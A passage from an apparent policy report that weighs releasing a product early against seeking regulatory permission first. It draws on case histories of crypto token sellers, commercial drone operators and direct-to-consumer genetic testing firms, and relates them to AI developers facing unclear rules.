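Companies that sold digital tokens in the late 2010s could not tell whether American securities law covered their product. A token is an entry on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and its holder can trade it or spend it on a service. Some companies sold tokens before asking regulators, and others asked first. Most of their cases have now ended, so they give a rough idea of p, the chance that the authorities forbid a product, and F, the cost of a ban to a firm that released early.

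### The orange-grove test

A company that sells a security, such as a share, must register the sale with the SEC and publish detailed information about its business, unless an exemption applies. Congress counted "investment contracts" as securities in 1933 but did not define the term. The Supreme Court defined it in 1946, in a case against W. J. Howey, a Florida company that sold strips of orange grove along with contracts to tend the trees. Under the Howey test, a sale is an investment contract if buyers put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

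Some tokens are easy to classify this way. If a start-up sells tokens to pay for software it hasn't written yet, and buyers hope the price will rise once the software works, those buyers are in much the same position as Howey's customers. A token that buys a fixed amount of an existing service is more like a bus ticket. Many tokens fell between the two, and it was unclear whether a token that began as an investment was still a security when strangers later traded it on an exchange.

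The SEC first applied the test to tokens in July 2017, when it concluded that tokens issued by the DAO, an investment fund that ran on software instead of managers, were securities. The DAO had collected about $150 million worth of ether, a digital currency, in 2016 before an attacker diverted roughly a third of it. In its announcement, the SEC (2017) wrote that each future case would depend on its own facts. Farrell Fritz's *SEC Provides Initial Coin Offering Guidance* (2017) stressed that the agency had not declared all tokens to be securities.

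The SEC treated the earliest token sellers most leniently. It never brought a case against the organisers of the 2014 ether sale, which raised about $18 million. It also took no action against the DAO's developers or the platforms that traded its tokens, though it believed they had broken the law. Cooley's *SEC Publishes Landmark Guidance on Blockchain Tokens* (2017) told clients not to expect the same leniency.

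### Kik and Telegram

Kik, a Canadian company with a messaging app, sold its Kin token in September 2017, about seven weeks after the DAO report. It raised $100 million, including more than $55 million from Americans. The sale excluded Canada. A provincial regulator there had told Kik that its plan looked like a securities offering, according to *Kik agrees to $5M penalty for unregistered ICO* (Sherry, 2020). Canada's legal test resembles Howey, so Kik had good reason to doubt its reading of American law.

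The SEC (2019) sued Kik in June 2019, alleging that its managers had expected to run out of money in 2017. A possible fine does little to deter a company in that position, because its owners stand to lose everything anyway and a successful sale might save them. The SEC also alleged that buyers could not purchase anything with Kik's token, Kin, when it was sold.

Kik argued in court that the phrase "investment contract" was too vague to enforce, which is close to the fair-notice argument discussed earlier. The judge rejected this argument and ruled for the SEC in September 2020 without a trial. Kik paid $5 million and had to give the agency 45 days' notice of any token sale for the next three years. The company called the case a "long, expensive, and public battle", according to Investment Executive's *Got Kik?*, and sold its messaging app while the case was running.

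Kik's penalty was 5 percent of what it had raised by selling tokens. The settlement did not require Kik to refund buyers, whose tokens were trading at about half the purchase price when the SEC sued. A company that knew it would lose in court would still have raised far more from the sale than it paid in penalties, though Kik also had legal bills and a damaged business.

Telegram, another messaging company, fared worse because the SEC acted before the company had delivered any tokens. In 2018 Telegram raised $1.7 billion from 171 buyers for 2.9 billion tokens called Grams, which it promised to deliver once its blockchain was ready. It reasoned that this first sale fell under an exemption for private sales to wealthy investors, and that Grams would be an ordinary commodity by the time the public could buy them.

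The SEC sued Telegram on 11 October 2019, less than three weeks before the company's deadline for delivering its tokens. Telegram said it had been discussing the project with the agency for 18 months. In March 2020 a judge blocked delivery, treating the private sale and the expected resale to the public as parts of one scheme. Telegram abandoned the project in May.

Under the settlement, which the SEC announced in *Telegram to Return $1.2 Billion to Investors and Pay $18.5 Million Penalty* (2020), Telegram had to return $1.224 billion to buyers. That was about 72 percent of what they had paid, because Telegram had spent part of the money. Telegram told reporters that it had already repaid more than $1.2 billion "either directly or in the form of loans" (Banking Dive, 2020).

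Telegram's buyers recovered most of their money because the SEC intervened before the launch, whereas Kik's buyers held a token that had lost half its value. But the company itself lost much more from the early intervention. Telegram had to refund its buyers and lost two years of work, and the $18.5 million penalty was a minor part of its total loss.

The project also continued after the injunction. Independent developers took over Telegram's published code and launched a token called Toncoin, which Telegram adopted in 2023. The authorities could stop the company but could not recall the code it had already published, just as they could not recall the weights of an open-weight model.

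### Ripple's half victory

Ripple, a payments company in San Francisco, began selling its XRP token in 2013. According to the SEC's later complaint, lawyers had told the company in 2012 that there was some risk of XRP counting as an investment contract, and had suggested contacting the agency. Ripple went ahead without an official answer.

The SEC sued Ripple in December 2020. Several American exchanges, including Coinbase, soon suspended trading in XRP, and its price fell by more than half in about a week. Existing XRP holders were the first to lose money from the lawsuit, and many of them were the ordinary investors the SEC exists to protect.

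In July 2023 the judge in the SEC's case against Ripple ruled differently on sales to institutions and sales on exchanges. Ripple had sold $728 million of XRP to institutions under written contracts and $757 million on exchanges, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC v. Ripple Labs* (2023). The judge found that the institutional sales were investment contracts because the buyers knew they were putting money into Ripple. The exchange sales were not investment contracts because those buyers did not know who was receiving their money, according to the ruling quoted in Blockworks' *Judge rules in SEC case vs Ripple*.

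The Ripple ruling extended the law's protection to professional investors but not to the public, an odd result for a statute meant to inform investors. Within weeks, another judge in the same courthouse declined to follow it. Ripple's fair notice defense failed for the institutional sales because the first judge thought Howey gave companies enough warning.

The SEC then asked for about $1.9 billion in penalties, repaid gains and interest. Fenwick's *SEC v. Ripple Decision Makes Waves in Digital Assets Enforcement* (2024) reports that Ripple had to pay $125 million. That averages about $98,000 for each of the 1,278 unlawful sales the judge counted. The judge refused to order disgorgement (repayment of unlawful gains) because the SEC had not shown that any institutional buyer lost money. The SEC did not allege fraud.

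Ripple's penalty was about 17 percent of its unlawful sales and 8 percent of its total cash sales. The company may have spent more on lawyers than on the penalty, since its chief executive said in 2023 that it would have spent $200 million on the case by the time it ended.

In 2025 the SEC, under new and friendlier leadership, agreed to cut Ripple's penalty to $50 million, but the judge refused to change the order, according to PYMNTS's *Ripple and SEC End Legal Battle by Dropping Appeals*. Both sides dropped their appeals that August, and the SEC's *Ripple Labs, Inc., Bradley Garlinghouse, and Christian A. Larsen* (2025) confirms that the full penalty and a ban on further unregistered sales remain in force.

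### Coinbase, which held back one product and kept selling another

In 2021, Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, planned to pay customers about 4 percent interest for lending out their stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. It told the SEC about the product, called Lend, before launching it. In September, the agency's staff said they would sue if Coinbase went ahead. Coinbase complained that competitors had offered similar accounts for years, then dropped the plan.

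Several of those competitors failed. BlockFi agreed to pay $100 million to federal and state authorities in February 2022 and went bankrupt that November. Celsius froze withdrawals in June 2022 and then went bankrupt, owing customers about $4.7 billion. Lend might have been safer, since Coinbase had promised to guarantee customers' principal. It is therefore unclear whether the SEC's warning saved Coinbase's customers money. But a developer that drops a product while rivals sell it may be giving up less than the rivals' early sales suggest.

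In July 2022 Coinbase petitioned the SEC to write rules for digital assets and included 50 specific questions. The agency refused 17 months later, only after Coinbase had gone to court for a reply. In January 2025 a federal appeals court found that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal, but did not order the agency to write rules.

Coinbase kept running its exchange, having concluded that the tokens it listed were not securities. The SEC had reviewed its disclosures before its shares began trading in April 2021, but such a review is not an approval of the business. In June 2023 the agency sued Coinbase for operating an exchange, broker and clearing agency without registering. A judge let most of the case proceed in March 2024, and in January 2025 allowed Coinbase to appeal before trial, according to Charltons Quantum's *US SEC Dismisses Civil Enforcement Action Against Coinbase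 Amid Crypto Regulatory Shift* (2025).

The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase on 27 February 2025, five weeks after President Trump took office for the second time. Coinbase paid the agency nothing, and its customers never lost access to the exchange. The SEC cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC (2025) said it wanted to develop clearer policy first and was not judging the merits. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for February 2025* (2025) reports that the agency also closed an investigation of the trading company Robinhood, though staff had warned the company in May 2024 that they might sue.

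Coinbase outlasted its opponents, but it and Ripple also each gave tens of millions of dollars to Fairshake, a political fund that backed candidates friendly to the industry in 2024. This resembles the strategy that Pollman and Barry described. Nobody can tell how much the donations affected the election or the SEC's decision, but only firms that had gone ahead and made money could afford them.

### TurnKey Jet and Diem, which asked

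TurnKey Jet, a small Florida company that charters private planes, wanted to sell tokens that customers could spend on flights. Coinspeaker's *SEC Issues Historic First ICO ‘No-Action’ Letter to TurnKey Jet* reports that the company's lawyer sent the SEC a first draft of its request for a no-action letter on 23 May 2018. The agency's staff issued the letter on 3 April 2019, more than ten months later.

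Crowdfund Insider's *SEC Issues First No Action Letter Regarding Tokenization of Digital Asset* reproduces the conditions in the SEC's letter to TurnKey. The company had to finish its platform before selling any tokens and could not use the proceeds to build it. Each token had to cost one dollar and buy one dollar's worth of flights, and customers could not move tokens outside the company's system. If TurnKey bought tokens back, it had to pay less than a dollar, and its advertising could not suggest that the price would rise.

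These conditions removed every reason to buy the token as an investment. Burr & Forman's *Old Is New* (2019) compared the result to a prepaid jet card, and Regulation Tomorrow's *SEC issues first no action letter for unregulated ICO* (2019) doubted that the letter would encourage other issuers. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, worried that issuing a letter for such an easy case might make people think securities law reached further than it did. The letter protected customers well, but Kik and Telegram would have learned little from it because they needed the proceeds from their token sales to build their networks.

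In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, later renamed Diem, a digital currency that it would run with a group of other companies. It promised Congress not to launch until regulators were satisfied. The group applied for a Swiss licence in 2020, then moved its plans to the United States in 2021 and arranged to issue the currency through a regulated bank, Silvergate. In January 2022 the group sold its technology to Silvergate for about $182 million, and its chief executive said it had become clear from talks with federal regulators that the project could not go ahead.

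Diem had no customers, so nobody lost deposits or got the cheap payments it promised. Unclear rules were part of its difficulty, but officials also feared a private currency with billions of potential users, run by a company many of them distrusted. Regulators might have treated the same application from a small firm more favorably.

Tether, by contrast, had issued a dollar stablecoin since 2014 without waiting for a federal framework. In 2021 it and an affiliated exchange paid $18.5 million to settle with New York's attorney general, and Tether paid $41 million to the CFTC, both over claims about the reserves behind its tokens. When Congress passed a stablecoin law, the Genius Act, in July 2025, Tether had more than $150 billion of tokens in circulation, while Diem had shut down three and a half years earlier.

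### Gemini and Binance

Gemini, an American exchange founded by Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, obtained a New York trust charter in 2015 and later advertised with the slogan "The revolution needs rules". Binance, which Changpeng Zhao started in 2017, served customers around the world for years without a fixed headquarters or the licences that many countries required.

Binance grew far larger than Gemini. Its share of trading on centralised exchanges, which hold customers' tokens for them, was around 30 percent or more through most of 2023 and 2024, while Gemini's was below 1 percent. Measures of trading volume vary and rely partly on the exchanges' own figures, but no plausible correction would close that gap. Licensing explains only part of the difference, because Binance also offered hundreds more tokens and low fees in many more countries. Coinbase, which held many state licences, was also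 far larger than Gemini.

In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to breaking US laws on money laundering, unlicensed money transmission and sanctions. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion and leave the American market completely. The CFTC put Binance's fees from American customers at $1.35 billion, less than a third of that amount. Changpeng Zhao, its chief executive, resigned, served four months in prison, and received a pardon from Trump in October 2025. The SEC's separate case, which did concern the unclear status of tokens, ended in May 2025 without a penalty.

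Binance's $4.3 billion penalty was for offences on which the law was clear. American authorities had told exchanges in 2013 that money-laundering rules applied to them. The penalty is therefore poor evidence about firms that act on a good-faith reading of an unclear rule. The contrast with the SEC's case suggests that such firms face very different risks from those that break clear rules.

Gemini also had a flawed record with customers. Its Earn product paid interest by lending customers' tokens to another company, Genesis, which stopped withdrawals in November 2022 while holding about $900 million of their assets. Customers got their tokens back in May 2024. Gemini paid New York's financial regulator $37 million over its failures in the programme.

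Gemini also paid the CFTC $5 million in January 2025 over misleading statements it had made in 2017 while seeking approval for a bitcoin futures contract. Asking for approval first carries a risk that a silent firm avoids, because an inaccurate statement in the request can be a separate offence. Gemini's affiliate waited from March 2020 until December 2025 for permission to run a derivatives exchange.

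Customers can't assume a firm is safe because it is friendly towards regulators. The exchange FTX had lobbied for new legislation and had an application before the CFTC when it collapsed in November 2022, having taken about $8 billion of customers' money. Asking officials what the rules are helps a firm that intends to follow them, but outsiders can't tell from the questions whether a firm intends to.

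### The law in late 2026

The SEC stated a general position on 17 March 2026, eight years and eight months after the DAO report. Its interpretation sorts tokens into five categories and treats only one, digital versions of ordinary securities, as securities in themselves. Jenner & Block's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification* notes that the interpretation binds both agencies, unlike earlier staff guidance, and names 18 tokens as digital commodities. The SEC also withdrew a 2019 staff framework that it had published the same day as TurnKey's letter.

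XRP and Cardano's ADA are both on the list of tokens that the SEC does not consider securities, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC and CFTC Lasso Crypto Assets into Federal Securities Corral* (2026). The SEC had called ADA a security in its 2023 complaint against Coinbase. It reversed its position in under three years, although Congress had not changed the definition of a security.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because a company can still sell a digital commodity through an investment contract. Paul, Weiss' *SEC and CFTC Release Interpretation on Application of Federal Securities Laws* explains that the contract ends when the issuer has kept its promises or buyers can no longer reasonably expect it to. After that, securities law doesn't apply to trades in the token. The interpretation answers the question that Telegram and Ripple fought over, but Kik's sale would probably still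 have been unlawful under it.

Orrick's *SEC Issues Interpretive Guidance on Crypto Asset Classification* (2026) points out that the interpretation has less legal weight than a formal rule. In August the SEC proposed such a rule, Regulation Crypto Assets, which would let a start-up raise up to $5 million over four years without registering, and let larger issuers raise up to $75 million in 12 months. Kik's $100 million sale would have exceeded both limits. Courts would still use the Howey test to decide what counts as an investment contract, according to Sullivan & Cromwell.

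The agency's staff have also gone back to issuing no-action letters for tokens. In the autumn of 2025 they gave one to DoubleZero, which rewards people for contributing to a communications network, and one to Fuse, an energy company that gives customers tokens for using power at off-peak times. Both tokens reward participation, which is a harder case than a prepaid flight.

Congress has not made any of this permanent. The Clarity Act would have divided oversight of tokens between the SEC and the CFTC, but it failed in the Senate on 15 September by 49 votes to 50, short of the 60 it needed to proceed (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). In August, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had argued that only legislation could stop the agency's work from "being unwound by a future rogue regulator" (quoted by Charltons Quantum).

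Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. That month, Democratic senators asked Atkins to abandon both the proposed rule and a five-year exemption for platforms that trade tokenised stocks (*Senate Banking Democrats Urge SEC Chair Atkins to Withdraw Regulation Crypto Assets*, 2026). A firm that built its business on the 2026 interpretation would risk the next administration reversing it, though this is a smaller risk than Kik took.

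### Did moving first pay?

| Firm | What it did | What it paid the authorities | What happened to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kik | Raised $100 million from tokens in 2017 | $5 million | No refund; tokens had lost half their value by 2019 |
| Telegram | Raised $1.7 billion in 2018 | $18.5 million | Due refunds of about 72 percent |
| Ripple | Sold about $1.5 billion of XRP for cash | $125 million | US exchanges suspended trading for up to two and a half years |
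| Coinbase | Dropped Lend but kept its exchange open | Nothing to the SEC | Kept access to the exchange |
| TurnKey Jet | Asked, and accepted narrow terms | Nothing | Could buy prepaid flights |
| Diem | Asked, and sold out | Nothing | Never had any |
| Gemini | Sought licences early | $42 million in the cases above | Earn customers waited 18 months for their tokens |
| Binance | Grew without licences | $4.3 billion | Americans had to leave |

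In the best-known cases, firms that moved first seem to have done better than the one that asked for permission. Kik and Ripple paid a small share of what they had raised, Coinbase kept its business, and regulators eventually accepted most of the product. Diem, which asked for permission, had to close. There are several reasons to be careful about drawing conclusions from these cases, including that they are the ones people remember.

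Companies held many hundreds of token sales in 2017 and 2018, and the SEC sued over only a few dozen. Most issuers therefore escaped punishment, so early release looks better than it would from the court cases alone. But most of their tokens became nearly worthless, so the sales were not a success for buyers or, in many cases, for the companies. LBRY, which sold tokens for a video-sharing network, faced a penalty of only $111,614, yet it announced in 2023 that it was closing under debts that included its legal bills. For a small company, penalties alone can therefore badly understate F.

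The same bias affects firms that asked the SEC first. The SEC publishes the letters it grants, but a company whose lawyers expect a refusal usually withdraws its request or drops the plan, leaving little trace. Nobody knows how many firms like TurnKey got a discouraging phone call in 2018, or how many of them benefited from it.

Politics determined several outcomes. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) notes that American regulation of tokens can change when control of the White House does. But the party in power is a poor guide by itself, because the SEC sued Kik, Telegram and Ripple during Trump's first term and dropped its case against Coinbase during his second. A company that launched in 2017 could not have predicted these shifts. If the 2024 election had gone the other way, Coinbase would probably have had to keep defending a case that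 a judge had already found strong enough to proceed, and its early launch might now look reckless.

The long wait for clear rules does support moving early. In the first section's example, a firm earned 10 million a month and guidance took six months. If guidance took 104 months, as it did for the token industry, the same firm would earn 1,040 million before it arrived, and an expected penalty of 60 million would hardly matter. But this calculation assumes that nobody acts against the firm in the meantime. The SEC obtained a judgment against Kik in three years and an order stopping Telegram before its product launched.

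Small penalties also give honest firms little reason to hold back. If a regulator catches one seller in ten, a fine must exceed ten times the gain to make an unlawful sale unprofitable on average. Kik's fine was a twentieth of its proceeds. Regulators could have deterred more of these sales by requiring refunds, as they did with Telegram, because a seller that must return the money gains little from breaking the rule.

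The low penalties are a useful guide for an AI developer only where its legal exposure is similar. The SEC's cases were mostly about registration, and the agency generally sought money and a promise not to repeat the sale. A developer facing export controls is in a position more like Telegram's than Kik's, because it could lose the launch after paying to build the model.

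## Whether asking brings an answer in time: commercial drones

Thousands of American drone operators asked their regulator for permission, whereas few token sellers asked the SEC. The drone operators' experience is therefore better evidence on T, the time a firm waits for an answer, and on what firms do while they wait.

### A ban without a regulation

In 1981 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls American airspace, published voluntary safety advice for people who flew model aircraft. Some businesses later relied on this advice to fly small camera drones. In February 2007 the agency stated in a policy notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007), that nobody could fly an unmanned aircraft without specific authority and that the 1981 advice covered only hobbyists.

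A business therefore needed an airworthiness certificate, as it would for any other aircraft. The FAA was issuing only experimental certificates for civil drones, and holders could not fly for hire. So in the FAA's view, nobody could legally fly a drone for pay, although no regulation written for small drones contained such a ban. The notice was guidance, and it was questionable whether it was legally binding.

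An FAA official told the industry in 2007 not to expect routine drone flights before 2011, according to the trade publication AIN (2007). In a February 2012 law, Congress ordered the agency to bring drones safely into the airspace by 30 September 2015 (Werfelman, 2012, *Joining In*). Section 333 of that law let the government approve some drones before it had written the rules. The FAA first used that power in September 2014.

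### Pirker and SkyPan, which flew anyway

In October 2011 Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, was paid to shoot a promotional video by flying a small foam aircraft around the University of Virginia. In 2013 the FAA demanded $10,000 from him, alleging that he had flown through a tunnel with traffic in it, close to a heliport and straight at a person on a pavement. It charged him with careless or reckless flying, which is an offence for any aircraft, rather than with flying for pay.

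An administrative law judge dismissed the case in March 2014. GPS World's *FAA Enforcement Action Dimissed against Commercial Drone User* (2014) reports that the judge found that the rules on "aircraft" did not cover model aircraft, and that the 2007 notice was either non-binding policy or an invalid attempt to make a rule. Commercial operators seemed free to fly for one day, until the FAA appealed, which suspended the ruling.

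The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears such appeals, reversed the decision that November in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014). It held that an aircraft is any device used for flight, with or without a pilot on board, and sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had flown recklessly. It added that the 2007 notice did not settle the matter. Pirker paid $1,100 in January 2015 without admitting guilt, according to Insurance Journal's *Drone Pilot Who Challenged FAA Authority Settles* (2015). More than three years after the flight, nobody had decided whether the FAA could use the notice to stop a careful operator from flying for pay.

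SkyPan took aerial photographs for clients such as Wells Fargo. The FAA accused it of 65 unauthorised flights over New York and Chicago between 2012 and 2014 and proposed a $1.9 million penalty, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. SkyPan settled in January 2017 for $200,000 and would owe up to $300,000 more if it broke the rules or the agreement. The FAA also accused it of breaking airspace rules in crowded skies, so the case is only partly an example of a firm misjudging an unclear ban.

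Both operators paid about a tenth of what the FAA first demanded, and most other operators paid nothing. *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, found that by April 2016 the FAA had opened 30 enforcement cases and collected $22,805 in total. Over the same period it had sent at least 625 letters explaining the rules. Inspectors often could not find out who was flying a drone. A small operator that flew without drawing attention therefore faced little risk of a fine, and any fine was likely to be small, but a company as well known as Amazon could hardly have counted on the same.

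### The search team that asked by email

Texas EquuSearch, a charity that looks for missing people, had used model aircraft with cameras since 2005 and credited their photographs with locating the remains of 11 people. On 21 February 2014 Gene Robinson, the volunteer who flew the aircraft, emailed an FAA inspector to ask whether the agency had changed its position. He wrote that the flights would continue unless the inspector gave a legal reason to stop them.

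Robinson's emails, attached to Texas EquuSearch's *Petition for Review* (2014), show that the inspector replied the same afternoon, saying that unauthorised flights were illegal, even for volunteer searches, and telling Robinson to "stop immediately". The inspector also offered to help with an emergency approval, which could take as little as a day. The charity's lawyers objected that only government bodies and their contractors could get such an approval.

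The charity grounded its aircraft. Its lawyers asked the FAA's chief counsel to withdraw the instruction, got no reply and went to court. The government's lawyers told the court that the email was the opinion of "a subordinate agency employee", according to AVweb's *FAA Drone Warnings Not Legally Binding*. On 18 July the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case. It ruled that the email was not a formal cease-and-desist letter and had no identified legal consequences, and that courts cannot review an agency's mere opinion about what the law requires.

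The charity had stopped flying for almost five months because of an email with no legal force. After the ruling, Courthouse News reported that the charity planned to fly until it received a valid order. But the court had not decided that the flights were legal. The FAA could still seek a fine, and an operator that had received such an email would struggle to argue that it lacked fair notice.

The FAA's enforcement policy made warnings riskier to ignore. From August 2015 it told inspectors to educate operators first and to consider formal discipline only if they then broke the rules wilfully. An operator that kept flying after a warning gave the agency evidence that it was doing so. To get a court to decide who was right, the operator had to risk a penalty or persuade the agency to issue a formal order.

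Under the Fifth Circuit's PredictIt ruling, a firm can sue if an agency withdraws its no-action letter, while a firm that receives an informal "no" usually can't. A firm that wants an answer it can challenge should therefore use a formal procedure if there is one. AI developers have the same problem with informal requests, such as the one the White House made to OpenAI in June 2026.

### Film companies and the exemption queue

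Seven film companies formally applied for exemptions under section 333, with help from Hollywood's trade association. An exemption is stronger than a no-action letter because it frees the holder from named regulations, while a no-action letter is only a promise not to enforce them. Cooley, the law firm that represented the companies, reports in *FAA to Allow Use of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles for Film Industry* that they filed on 27 May 2014. The FAA approved six of the applications on 25 September and asked the seventh company for more information.

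The companies had offered to use licensed pilots, keep the drones in sight and fly only over closed sets. The FAA added an inspection before each flight and a ban on flying at night. These were its first approvals of commercial drone flights in the continental United States. The two operations it had approved earlier were limited to the Arctic, according to State Aviation Journal's *FAA Releases Statement on Texas Equusearch UAS Court Decision*.

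By the day of the announcement, another 40 requests were waiting. Early reviews took as long as 215 days. In the spring of 2015 the FAA began using contractors and a template to approve any request that closely resembled one it had already granted. Monthly approvals rose from 34 in March to 314 in May, and by August 2016 the FAA had granted more than 5,500 requests. It met its goal of answering within 120 days until it received too many requests.

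In the earlier example of a hosted model, asking was better than releasing only if the answer came within about four and a half months. The film companies waited almost exactly four months, which would have been just soon enough, but an applicant that waited 215 days would have missed the limit by about two and a half months.

The FAA sped up approvals by checking applicants less. Its contractors worked from a checklist and relied on what applicants told them, and nobody tested whether operators understood the conditions of their exemptions. The auditors describe one operator who flew a mile from a major airport, although the exemption required a distance of at least five nautical miles. The operator admitted to not having read the exemption properly.

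### Amazon's obsolete aircraft

Amazon wanted drones that could deliver small packages within 30 minutes. Amazon (2014) complained in a July petition that hobbyists could fly outdoors while a company could test only indoors or abroad. That December it warned the FAA that it would move more of its testing to other countries, according to Fortune's *Upset with regulations, Amazon warns it could move drone tests abroad* (2014).

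On 19 March 2015, eight months after the petition, the FAA gave Amazon an experimental certificate to test one drone design outdoors. Five days later Paul Misener, an Amazon vice president, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had already replaced that design (Greene 2015, *Amazon says FAA drone approval already obsolete*). He added that no other country had made Amazon wait more than one or two months to begin testing (quoted in Transport Topics, *Amazon Says Approval for Drone Tests Too Little, Too Late*).

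Amazon was lobbying for faster approvals, so it had a reason to make the delay sound worse than it was. The FAA later granted the July petition too, and by June 2015 Amazon was testing in the United States as well as abroad. Misener then acknowledged that the agency had streamlined its approvals. Amazon lost some months of American testing, but the project continued because the company could afford to work in several countries. A start-up with one workshop in Seattle would have had nowhere else to test.

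Upstart had a similar problem with its lending model, which changed faster than its regulator could review it. The FAA eventually solved the problem for small drones by regulating the pilot and the flight instead of certifying designs. A company could then change its aircraft without asking the FAA again.

### The general rule, and the one still missing

That solution came in Part 107, the general rule for drones under 55 pounds. It lets anyone who passes a knowledge test fly a drone for business without an airworthiness certificate, by day and within sight. The rule took effect on 29 August 2016, 11 months after Congress's deadline and nine and a half years after the 2007 notice.

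AIN's *IG Faults FAA Oversight of Commercial Drone Exemptions* (2016) reports that by 2 December the FAA had processed 22,048 applications for pilot certificates under the new rule. That is four times the number of exemptions it had granted in two years. The certificates are for pilots and the exemptions were for companies, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people had been waiting for a rule and would never have applied for an exemption.

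Operators still needed a waiver for flights that Part 107 did not allow, such as flights at night or over people. TV Technology's *IG Audits FAA Over Drone Waiver Process* reported that the FAA received over 1,000 waiver requests in the months after the rule took effect and granted over 300. In 2021, the FAA amended the rule to allow some of those flights without a waiver.

Package delivery requires drones to fly beyond the pilot's sight, and most such flights still need individual permission. The proposed general rule for them is Part 108. The FAA missed Congress's September 2024 deadline for a proposal. In June 2025 President Trump set a deadline of 1 February 2026 for the final text. The agency published its proposal in August 2025, missed the president's deadline as well, and sent the final text to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. On 3 December, four days before the deadline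 in the 2024 statute, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the review was still going on.

| Question | Asked or opened | Answered | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| May EquuSearch keep flying? | 21 February 2014 | The same day, informally | Hours |
| May film companies fly on closed sets? | 27 May 2014 | 25 September 2014 | 4 months |
| May Amazon test outdoors? | July 2014 | March 2015, for an old design | 8 months |
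| What are the rules for small commercial drones? | February 2007 | August 2016 | 9½ years |
| What are the rules for flights beyond sight? | February 2007 | Not by 3 December 2026 | Over 19 years |

### Did the exemptions supply evidence for the rule?

The exemptions could have served as a trial for Part 107. Every holder had to report each month where it had flown, with which aircraft, and whether anything had gone wrong. But the reports went to the FAA's air traffic branch, which passed them to the safety branch only on request, and nobody analysed them routinely. For four months one operator's reports showed night flights, which its exemption prohibited. The FAA noticed only when an inspector asked for the reports after a complaint.

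The FAA also had little time to learn from exempted flights before it proposed the rule in February 2015, five months after the first six exemptions and before approvals rose sharply that spring. Thousands of operators flew under exemptions before the final rule, but the auditors found that the agency's data were too scattered to show trends or risks.

Officials may have learned more from the applications. To approve requests by template, they needed standard conditions, such as flying by day, within sight and below 400 feet. Part 107 has similar limits. But the FAA was working on the template and the rule at the same time, so the draft rule may have shaped the template. A regulatory sandbox for AI would have the same weakness if officials did not read the reports that firms filed.

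Better evidence might not have produced the Part 108 rule much sooner. The FAA ran a programme from 2017 to 2020 to test drone operations, including their integration with other air traffic, but took another five years to propose the rule. DroneXL (2026) blames the latest delay on a dispute over the proposal to make crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position yield to drones in some airspace. Tests can show how often aircraft come close to each other, but not whether private pilots or delivery companies should be responsible for preventing this.

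### Why AI developers are in a different position

Congress put the FAA in charge of airspace decades before camera drones were sold, so the safety board could bring Pirker's drone under existing law by interpreting the legal definition of "aircraft." No American agency has comparable power over AI models, and the Commerce Department's attempt to apply export law to hosted models depends on a disputed interpretation of that law.

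A drone company that got no answer from the FAA therefore could not fly legally, at least in the agency's view, and lost business every month it waited. By contrast, an American AI developer that gets no answer can usually release its model, so it has less reason to ask. If it waits for a reply, it gives up income that the law may never have required it to give up.

An FAA exemption was also valuable because it lifted an existing requirement. An agency with no general licensing power over AI models has no such requirement to lift, so it can only promise not to bring a case itself.

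An AI regulator would also struggle to copy the FAA's template. The agency began answering faster because thousands of people wanted to do nearly the same thing with similar machines. Only a few companies build frontier models, and each new model may have abilities that no earlier one had. A template would suit the many smaller firms that build similar products on existing models.

The drone comparison fits best when an AI product enters a market that a regulator already controls. For example, the FDA's authority over medical devices may extend to software that diagnoses illness.

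## Whether delay protects the public: genetic tests and health chatbots

The FDA gained power over medical devices in 1938, and since 1976 it has also reviewed many of them before sale. In 2007 companies started selling genetic tests online, and it was unclear whether the tests were medical devices. A customer ordered a kit, mailed back a tube of saliva, and later read on a website which diseases their genes made more likely, without seeing a doctor.

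Genetic testing companies released their tests before the FDA had stated a position, and researchers then studied the customers. Genetic testing therefore gives better evidence than tokens or drones of how much early release harms other people. The example in the first section used only an assumed figure for that harm.

### The gap in the rules

The FDA reviews test kits that manufacturers sell to hospitals and doctors. It also claimed power over laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs, but for decades it mostly chose not to use that power. Another federal agency inspects the laboratories to check whether they measure accurately, but not whether the results are any guide to a patient's health.

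Nobody had settled whether the same leniency covered tests sold directly to consumers. 23andMe, the best-known seller, could point out that a laboratory processed every sample. The FDA could reply that the company mailed kits to the public like any other manufacturer, and that the laboratory relied on DNA chips from another company, Illumina.

### 23andMe and the FDA

In May 2010 Pathway Genomics announced plans to sell genetic test kits in Walgreens drugstores. The FDA wrote to the company, and the plan collapsed, according to California Healthline's *FDA To Oversee Genetic Test Kits Aimed at Consumers*. On 10 June the agency sent letters to 23andMe, Navigenics, deCODE Genetics, Knome and Illumina, telling them their products were medical devices that needed FDA approval (Bloomberg Law's *FDA Asserts Authority Over Genetic Test Products Sold Directly to Consumers* (2010) lists the recipients).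 The FDA told 23andMe that the company's test did not count as laboratory-developed, because no single laboratory both developed and used it.

The companies knew the FDA's position from that day, but the agency did not order anyone to stop selling. Alberto Gutierrez, who ran the responsible office, told a reporter that such an order would be unfair because the agency had not clearly told the companies beforehand that they needed approval. In effect, he gave them fair notice without a court requiring it, and 23andMe kept selling for another three years.

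In July and September 2012, 23andMe filed applications with the FDA for several of its reports under a procedure called 510(k), in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA asked for more data. In January 2013 the company replied that it was finishing its accuracy studies and planning others on labelling, which would take several months. The FDA never received the data and treated the applications as withdrawn. It heard nothing from the company after May, while 23andMe began advertising on television.

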